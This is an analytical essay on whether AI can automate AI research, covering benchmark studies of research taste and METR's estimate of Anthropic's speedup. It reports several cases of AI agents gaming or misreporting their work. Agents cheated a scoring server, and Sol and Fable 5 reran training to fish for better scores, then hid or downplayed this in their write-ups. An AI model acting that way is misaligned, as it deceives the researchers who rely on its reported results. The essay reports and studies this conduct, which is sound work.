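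The eight tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. The Researcher gets about five billion tokens (fragments of text) from unfiltered web pages in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text, and every language counts equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher can test whether that works better than using less Zulu, but has time for only a limited number of experiments in 40 hours.

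For comparison, 24 people with research experience in the relevant fields worked under the same limits and with the same Coder. At least two people attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt served as the human standard for that task. A model's "compute multiplier" is 2 if it needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the best expert 40.

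Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is like needing about 17 hours for a result that took the expert 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result.

The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching a good result.

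They are also still worse than the experts at judging whether a result means anything. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random numbers. In the example of the long mathematics solutions, repeating the experiment this way would show whether the three-point gain was luck.

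Researchers at AI companies often have no reliable score to guide them. Jaffe and Sherburn simulated this on four tasks by hiding the score and the scoring method from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. If Opus 5.5 lost the same proportion, its multiplier would be about 1.1.

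Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check how original the work was. In 540 of the models' final submissions, it found many new combinations of published methods and some altered methods, but no important component that was missing from the literature. It found none in the human submissions either, of which 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined known methods and 8% altered one. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI can search efficiently among known ideas. It can't show whether people are better at inventing, because the check found no important new component in either group's work.

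### Closing 97% of a gap

AI beat people by a wider margin in Anthropic's experiment of April 2026, in which Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. People may one day face the same difficulty with AI systems more capable than they are. In the experiment, a weak "teacher" model helps to train a stronger "student", and the measure of success is

share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

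The best possible score is the one the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the student could reach 80% (invented figures), recovering 23% of the gap would bring the student to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

Anthropic reports that two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising published methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, each from a deliberately vague starting direction. They had a shared forum for their findings and a server that scored their attempts. The nine copies recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

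The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112. Being able to buy that much work for $22 an hour is an advantage of AI, but the result doesn't show that an hour of an agent's judgement is better than an hour of a researcher's.

The method also did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models in Anthropic's products. The Decoder went further, writing in its headline that the results "vanished in production". Agents that test hundreds of ideas against one score tend to find some that work only for that score or that pair of models. Some of the agents also cheated the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated.

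In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for faults such as deception and flattery. The best method for reducing deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Methods that agents discover can therefore keep working after at least a modest increase in scale, though here too the agents had benchmarks to aim at.

Anthropic concludes from the April experiment that automated research is already practical where a program can grade the outcome. It expects the bottleneck in alignment research to become designing good evaluations, meaning measures that agents can optimize without exploiting flaws in them. METR gave models a similar task in November, and according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), its researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. For now, people still have to supply the measures that automated research needs.

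### Could the model pick a better next step?

Most research involves a series of smaller decisions about what to do next. To test how well Claude makes them, Anthropic looked through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only what had happened before the detour, and asked them to suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and the newer Mythos Preview's in 64%.

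Anthropic had deliberately selected moments when the human could have done better. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

How often the model would be right overall depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they go wrong in a fraction f of these moments, and we apply both percentages to the same model, its suggestion is better in

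0.64 × f + 0.20 × (1 − f)

of them. If researchers went wrong a quarter of the time (an invented figure), the model's suggestion would be better in 31% of cases. To be better more than half the time, it would need researchers to go wrong in at least 68% of them. A researcher who already knew which moments were the bad ones could ask Claude only then, but in that case they would hardly need the advice.

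Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, either, so the judge could see where the researcher's choice had led but had to guess where the model's suggestion would have. TasteVal is stronger evidence in this respect because the Coder ran the experiments. The most informative part of Anthropic's test is the rise from 51% to 64% in about five months, since the models faced the same moments. Anthropic gives no trend for the moments when the human chose well.

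### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could come up with something new. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong existing technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either model to have seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times as much as in TasteVal, and no internet access.

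On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that came from breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their written reasoning shows they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own at all. A company that used such agents would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents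 saved.

Before Epoch AI finished its report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without attribution. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several experiments went badly. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so a lack of ideas can't be the only thing limiting the models.

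The human standard in this test is very high. SDPO is one successful method from a field in which many researchers try many things. Epoch AI did not ask other researchers to attempt the same task, and most of them might well have failed too. So although these models could not reproduce SDPO, the test does not show that they are worse than a typical researcher.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw a similar lack of new ideas when it had AI agents attempt a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It cut off the agents' internet access, partly because agents in its earlier tests seemed to focus too much on other people's entries. Models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. People competing on the same problem had earlier produced Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's numbers during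 training, which cut the training time by about a fifth.

### Two unpublished research questions

The tests described so far had either a measure of success or a judge who knew the outcome. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle a research question that has neither. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The papers' own authors then reviewed the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation".

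One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own thinking and writing, and a separate budget for chips. The reviewers gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

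The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost every fault in their computing set-up without help. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who gave predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas.

The agents' problems began when their first experiments failed. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

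The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. But it listed serious problems next to trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Neither the agents nor their AI reviewers showed much ability to tell which criticisms were fatal, which is a large part of research taste.

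A second attempt at the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, failed in much the same way. Unlike the first attempt, though, this one spent its money too quickly. Sol used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach after spending months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, both reviewers objected mainly to poor choices of data and conclusions that did not follow, which are hard to explain by bias or a shortage of time.

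Even here, people had chosen the questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let an agent choose its own question within a broad area that a person described in a sentence or two. All five runs produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of a conference workshop, which is lower than that of the main conference. This is weak evidence, partly because only AI judged the papers. In the shadow evaluation, the AI reviewers mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts thought were much worse. Fujimura's papers also applied new technology to social problems, so they are weak evidence of whether AI can choose good problems in AI R&D.

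### Why the results differ

The results differ only partly because some of these tests used newer models than others. Opus 4.8 wrote both of the rejected papers, yet its multiplier in TasteVal was 0.84, not far behind the best expert's, so the tests must also require different things.

| Test | Score available during the work | New idea needed | Could the model know the answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
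| TasteVal | Yes | No | No | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
| Weak teacher, strong student | Yes | Improvement on known methods | No | 97% of the gap, against 23% for people |
| Next step | No | No | No | Better than the human in 64% of weak moments and about 20% of strong ones |
| Inventing a training method | Yes | Yes | No for Sol and Fable 5; yes for newer models | 15% of the human gain for Sol; no improvement for Fable 5 |
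| Unpublished papers | No, only AI reviews | Yes | No | Both rejected |

People set the goal in all five tests, so the tests provide almost no evidence about whether AI can decide what is worth working on. Anthropic lists this decision among the things people still do better.

Having a score clearly helps, because an agent can use it to see when an approach has failed, which the agents with the unpublished papers could not work out for themselves. But a missing score can't explain all of the agents' difficulties. TasteVal's models kept about half of their efficiency when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, and the models in Epoch AI's test failed even though they had one.

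The need for a new idea seems to matter at least as much. In TasteVal, a good combination of published methods could beat the experts because they were also combining published methods. Sol scored 15% with the same strategy in Epoch AI's test. The human competition was also weaker in TasteVal, since two researchers with a week are easier to beat than a published breakthrough. This may explain much of the difference between 97% and 15%.

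Prior knowledge can make a model look more inventive than it is. Astra's idea would have looked both good and original if Epoch AI hadn't recognised it as SDPO, an existing method. A test of invention therefore needs an answer that is newer than the model's training data, and testers have to find another one each time a new model comes out.

### Is research taste just another skill?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Todd (2026) argues this more fully in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, saying that sceptics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks whose results are hard to check. He accepts that AI's research taste may be improving more slowly than most of its skills, but thinks it is probably still improving fast.

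In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also worked on the shadow evaluation, so some of the best evidence for their view comes from their own research.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Suppose, using invented figures, that both kinds of ability double every year and that open-ended ability is two years behind. If they are at 4 and 1 today, they will be at 16 and 4 in two years. The gap will have grown from 3 to 12, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect, but the delay will still be two years, as Todd would expect. The delay matters more for predicting when AI could automate research, and the gap would be a lasting obstacle only if the delay kept getting longer.

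Some of the evidence favours Todd. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, the older and newer models lost a similar share of their efficiency, so there was no sign that progress is slower without a score. At the recent pace of progress, losing half its efficiency puts a model about three months behind. Kirgis and colleagues had also cited as evidence a complex board game at which leading models did not improve even after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models improve substantially over ten attempts.

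Originality has been slower to appear. The TasteVal multiplier rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 in 2023 to Opus 5.5, but no model in the test produced a really new component. Significant changes to published methods, a lesser form of originality, have become more common. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, they appeared in at most one in 30 of any model's submissions.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and Astra earned an average of 65% of the available marks on tasks that included planning research projects, but also other work such as graphic design. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task that one Epoch AI researcher took from his own job. The two attempts used different tasks and marking, so their results don't establish a trend. Mantell and Stewart (2026) answer "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*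 to the question of whether AI could replace Epoch's staff.

Forecasts of AI progress can depend heavily on parts of research taste that nobody has measured, such as the ability to choose problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend, restated in terms of general ability, into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. To get that result, they had to assume that AI is improving as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments. They call the calculation naive and warn that progress will be slower than it implies if problem choice improves more slowly.

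Todd's argument is stronger on designing experiments, where there is a steep measured trend. There isn't yet a measured trend for choosing problems or recognising dead ends. These skills may also matter less than they seem to. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that companies might be able to automate AI R&D without agents that can answer open-ended questions like theirs, if most progress comes from improving things that a program can score.

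Researchers are planning larger tests, but most will still use a fixed score. OpenRSI, a project with academic partners, plans tasks that use up to about 20,000 hours of H100 time per attempt, with fixed programs to check the results. These tasks would show whether AI's skill at choosing experiments holds at a scale closer to real model development. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. A rise in the original authors' scores from one generation of models to the next would be the first direct measurement of how fast AI is improving at open-ended research.

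## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. METR tried to measure the R&D speedup from the models themselves, whereas code counts and staff surveys are only indirect evidence of it. But the estimate covers one company, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence for it.

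### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to interview about 15 Anthropic employees and study internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try these models itself and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

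Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

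Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### How the index works

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the index to place models on one scale even if they took different tests. It assigns each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and assumes that

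score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a controls how sharply scores rise with ability. A program then finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The curve has the same shape as the one METR uses for time horizons, but here the difficulty of a test comes from how well AI models do on it, not from how long it takes people.

Suppose there are two benchmarks, with difficulties of 0 and 4, and a is 1 for both (all these figures are invented).

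| | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Model with ability 4 | 98% | 50% |

The better model gains 10 points on one benchmark and 38 on the other, but both gains represent the same two units of ability. The index can therefore keep rising after the easy benchmark is saturated, as long as harder ones remain. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On the easy benchmark in the example, a model with an ability of 5 would score only about one point more than a model with an ability of 4, and a few faulty questions could hide that difference.

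In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year at the new rate therefore equals about 23 months at the old rate, with a range of 18 to 34 months.

The true uncertainty is larger because, as Brinsa explains, the interval covers only errors in the models' scores. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how difficulty is spread across tasks. The index has no natural unit, so someone has to decide whether a step between two hard benchmarks is as large as a step between two easy ones. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

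### A lasting change, or a late one?

Including unreleased models changes the result considerably. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at much the same rate before and after it. The newer internal models don't fit that explanation. Adding them also raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. METR dated each internal model by when most employees could use it, so the trend reflects what was available inside the company.

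Including models from all developers, however, lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which could exaggerate its later rise, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

After METR published, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts begun that year. Nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, and nostalgebraist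 suggests that Anthropic's doubling may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

This would help explain the industry's figure of 1.4. If OpenAI had already sped up by late 2024, the industry's "before" period included much of OpenAI's fast progress, which makes the later change look smaller. An early speedup at OpenAI would also mean that a company can double its pace and sustain it with little help from AI.

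METR's position is partly compatible with this. It judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The 80% refers to what was keeping progress fast in October 2026. A new training method could have started the acceleration and AI could have sustained it, but the index can't show this, because a doubling of its slope looks the same whatever the cause.

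### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The public version includes little else of METR's reasoning. Cotra, who saw only that version, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was now the main cause. METR calls the 80% figure a guess with substantial uncertainty.

The interviews suggest how AI might be having this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. In the earlier example of the long mathematics solutions, a researcher could test several ways of filtering the data in the time it once took to write one. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company,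 wrote that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic staff also voted with emoji in informal Slack polls. Brinsa reports that in October, their average answer was that the company's best internal model sped up their work about twelvefold. METR treats this as very loose evidence. The poll is even easier to doubt than the March survey, which had a median of four, because people who enjoy using the newest model may be more likely to vote. It also measures how much faster staff think they work, rather than how much faster the company progresses. Under Greenblatt's formula, if compute stayed the same, a twelvefold gain would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's interval.

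For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, nevertheless considers the main finding significant and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the details of this bottleneck analysis.

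### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose where information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

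Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them because the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. This argument is reasonable, because a precise account of which parts of training had sped up, and by how much, would help a rival decide where to put its effort. But the same argument applies to almost any good evidence about R&D speedup, so a company that follows it consistently will ask the public to take the most important figures on trust.

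Full publication might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. METR also has an incentive to be careful about what it says, because criticizing redactions could, as it acknowledges, affect its future access to companies. But the conclusion it published, that Anthropic was speeding up, was inconvenient for the company, whose chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down at the time.

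### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Three months earlier, Anthropic had given its own answer in a risk report covering February to July. The company again rated the risk from automated R&D as "low". But the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in the rating, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. Once a model passes every test, the tests can no longer show that it is too weak to be dangerous, so the argument that the risk is low depends more on the speed of research.

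The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which Brinsa describes as less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

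The public sentence was accurate, but readers might have thought it meant 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

The distinction mattered because Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research is a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had also agreed with the conclusion of the February report while rejecting much of its argument. By November, Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold, based on METR's assessment and the wording of the company's policy.

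METR's 1.9 can't be compared directly with the policy's threshold because the two use different baselines. METR compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% above METR's baseline (an invented figure), the speedup would be 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6. But AI was already helping with some work in 2025, which makes METR's baseline too fast, and correcting for that would raise the speedup.

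The policy also requires AI to be a plausible cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Whether this meets the threshold depends on how strictly one reads the policy, which doesn't require AI to be the only cause.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so if their size is growing no faster than before, all of the acceleration has to come from better algorithms.

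Suppose algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of progress and training runs one-third. If the contribution from training runs stays the same, the contribution from algorithms must rise from 2/3 to 5/3 for the total to double, so algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra gets the same range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much AI contributed.

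Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and the compute stays on its old path, the researcher uplift has to be the square of the improvement in algorithms, or about 4 to 9. Greenblatt's figure of 5.3 for doubling overall progress comes from nearly the same calculation.

Cotra then raises the estimate, because when research speeds up, people use up the easy discoveries sooner and each further improvement takes more work. Companies used to compensate by hiring, but they can't suddenly hire much faster, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new rate. After several months of this, Cotra guesses, the uplift might need to be about 10.

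That figure of 10 is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, which Cotra finds surprising. The match is only weak confirmation, because the polls were loose and the 10 rests on many assumptions. The evidence on code supports a central estimate of roughly 2 to 2.5, though only for the second quarter of 2026. Either researchers gained an enormous amount between spring and autumn, or something else also contributed and they needed less of a gain than Cotra calculates.

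### Faster researchers need more chips

That other contribution could be R&D compute, the computing power a company uses for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use a separate share of a company's chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers speed up, it has a strong reason to give them more chips too.

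The argument uses Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive and the number of chips stays the same. There are now twice as many ideas for each chip to test, so one more chip adds 2^0.55 (about 1.46) times as much progress as it did before. If chips still cost the same, the company should keep adding them until its R&D compute has doubled too.

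Research then goes twice as fast. The faster researchers contribute a factor of 1.46 to that doubling and the extra chips a factor of 1.37, which is a split of 55% to 45% on a logarithmic scale. If the 80% that METR credits to AI is split in the same proportions, 44% of the acceleration is due to AI and 36% to R&D compute. The remaining 20% is still due to other causes.

This would also resolve much of the puzzle about uplift. If R&D compute grows in proportion to researchers' productivity, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast requires an uplift of only 2.5, not 5.3, and the evidence from code can support an uplift of that size.

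The calculation assumes that Anthropic adjusts its compute quickly and that each extra chip costs the same as the last. The second assumption is doubtful because Anthropic has to buy more chips in a tight market or take them from training runs and paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli considers this problem. AI's share of the combined effect reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra chip rises about 2.5-fold each time R&D compute doubles.

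But it would take much less to overturn Tadepalli's headline claim that AI's share of the whole acceleration is below half. In the same model, the share reaches 50% if the cost rises by 15% with each doubling, and 57% if it rises by half. Costs could easily rise that much. Tadepalli has shown that R&D compute may have contributed a good deal, which METR's public text doesn't rule out, but hasn't shown that it contributed more than AI did.

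Two other pieces of evidence favour Tadepalli. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, which suggests that labour's exponent should be smaller than 0.55. And one of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed said they were now limited by ideas and compute rather than by code. Barlark reports that if researchers and chips can't easily replace each other, AI's share stays under 75% even when the cost of a chip rises fourfold with each doubling.

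Some of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra chips. In that case METR can fairly credit AI with both, and Tadepalli suspects it did. This way of counting may suit someone who wants to know whether better AI will keep speeding up research. Tadepalli's is more useful for deciding whether to regulate R&D compute, because a cap on chips would have prevented part of the acceleration however good the AI was.

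Anthropic could test the objection with figures it already has. If its R&D compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, Tadepalli's explanation is wrong.

### Does the gain feed on itself?

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to produce another improvement at least as large. A company that doubles its pace of progress once and then holds it steady is moving fast, but it doesn't meet this condition. The strength of the feedback from AI improvements to research can be measured by dividing the size of the further improvement by the size of the first.

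Suppose people's own work improves AI by 100 units. With a loop strength of 0.15, the better AI adds another 15 units, which lead to 2.25 more, and the total levels off at about 118. With a strength of 1, every round adds another 100 units and progress sustains itself. With a strength of 1.2, the rounds add 120 units, then 144, and keep growing.

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Naam (2026) argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that the field may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra makes nearly the same observation about easy discoveries running out, but draws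 a much more alarming conclusion.

Naam also argued, on September 27, that there were no signs of acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR reported one at Anthropic. Naam had acknowledged that he could be wrong, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the debate needed better data.

### Forethought's case for a stronger loop

Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, analyse what would happen if AI did all of the research. Their analysis centres on r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort ever spent on software doubles. For example, if cumulative effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 10 months, r is 1.2.

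Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all its research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months (an invented figure).

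| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | 32 years | 49 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2 years |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 0.8 months | 1.2 years |

Forethought's central estimate is about 1.2, based on how quickly software has improved in the past as research effort grew. Its range, from 0.4 to 3.6, covers outcomes from near-stagnation to an explosion. Lowering the central estimate by a fifth would put it below 1. The evidence therefore leans only slightly towards a self-sustaining loop. The table also leaves out training time and the physical limits on how efficient software can become.

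### Can both be right?

Naam's figure describes the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the work, while Forethought's r describes a loop that runs entirely on AI. The two are connected by how much better AI adds to research effort:

loop strength = r × e

Here e is the number of times research effort doubles when AI becomes twice as capable. If AI does all the research, e is 1 and the loop strength is r. If r is 1.2 today but e is only 1/8, the strength is 0.15, in the middle of Naam's range. So the loop could be far too weak to cause a runaway explosion now, yet strong enough after full automation. Naam doubts that even full automation would cause one, so he and Forethought disagree, but measuring today's loop can't show which of them is right.

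METR's results allow a rough check on the loop's present strength. If human effort keeps growing at its old rate, a loop of strength s eventually makes progress 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would be without it. A strength of 0.1 to 0.2 therefore makes progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, and doubling the speed requires a strength of 0.5. The next table shows the strength implied by each of METR's estimates, assuming AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

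| METR's analysis | Overall speedup | Speedup due to AI | Implied loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative methods | 1.1 | 1.08 | 0.07 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.32 | 0.24 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| Highest of the alternative methods | 2.9 | 2.52 | 0.60 |

The main analysis implies a loop at least twice as strong as Naam calculated, but less than half the strength needed to sustain itself. With models from all developers, the result is only just above Naam's range. Tadepalli's split would lower the main figure to about 0.28, because AI's contribution would be smaller.

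These numbers assume that the loop takes full effect within a year. But new models take months to train, so some of the benefit from the latest ones hasn't arrived yet. The speedup could also include a one-time gain from coding agents, which would make the loop look stronger than it is. As AI takes over more of the research, e should rise, so a strength of 0.42 in 2026 could become much higher in 2027 even if r stays the same.

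More AECI measurements would help show whether the rate of improvement is still rising. Scores since October 2025 could have risen steadily at 1.9 times the old rate, or at 1.5 times in the first half of that period and 2.3 times in the second. A single line fitted to a year of scattered points can't distinguish between these. If the feedback loop is weak, the rate should level off near its present value, but if the loop is close to sustaining itself, the rate should keep climbing even when Anthropic's staff and compute grow no faster than before.
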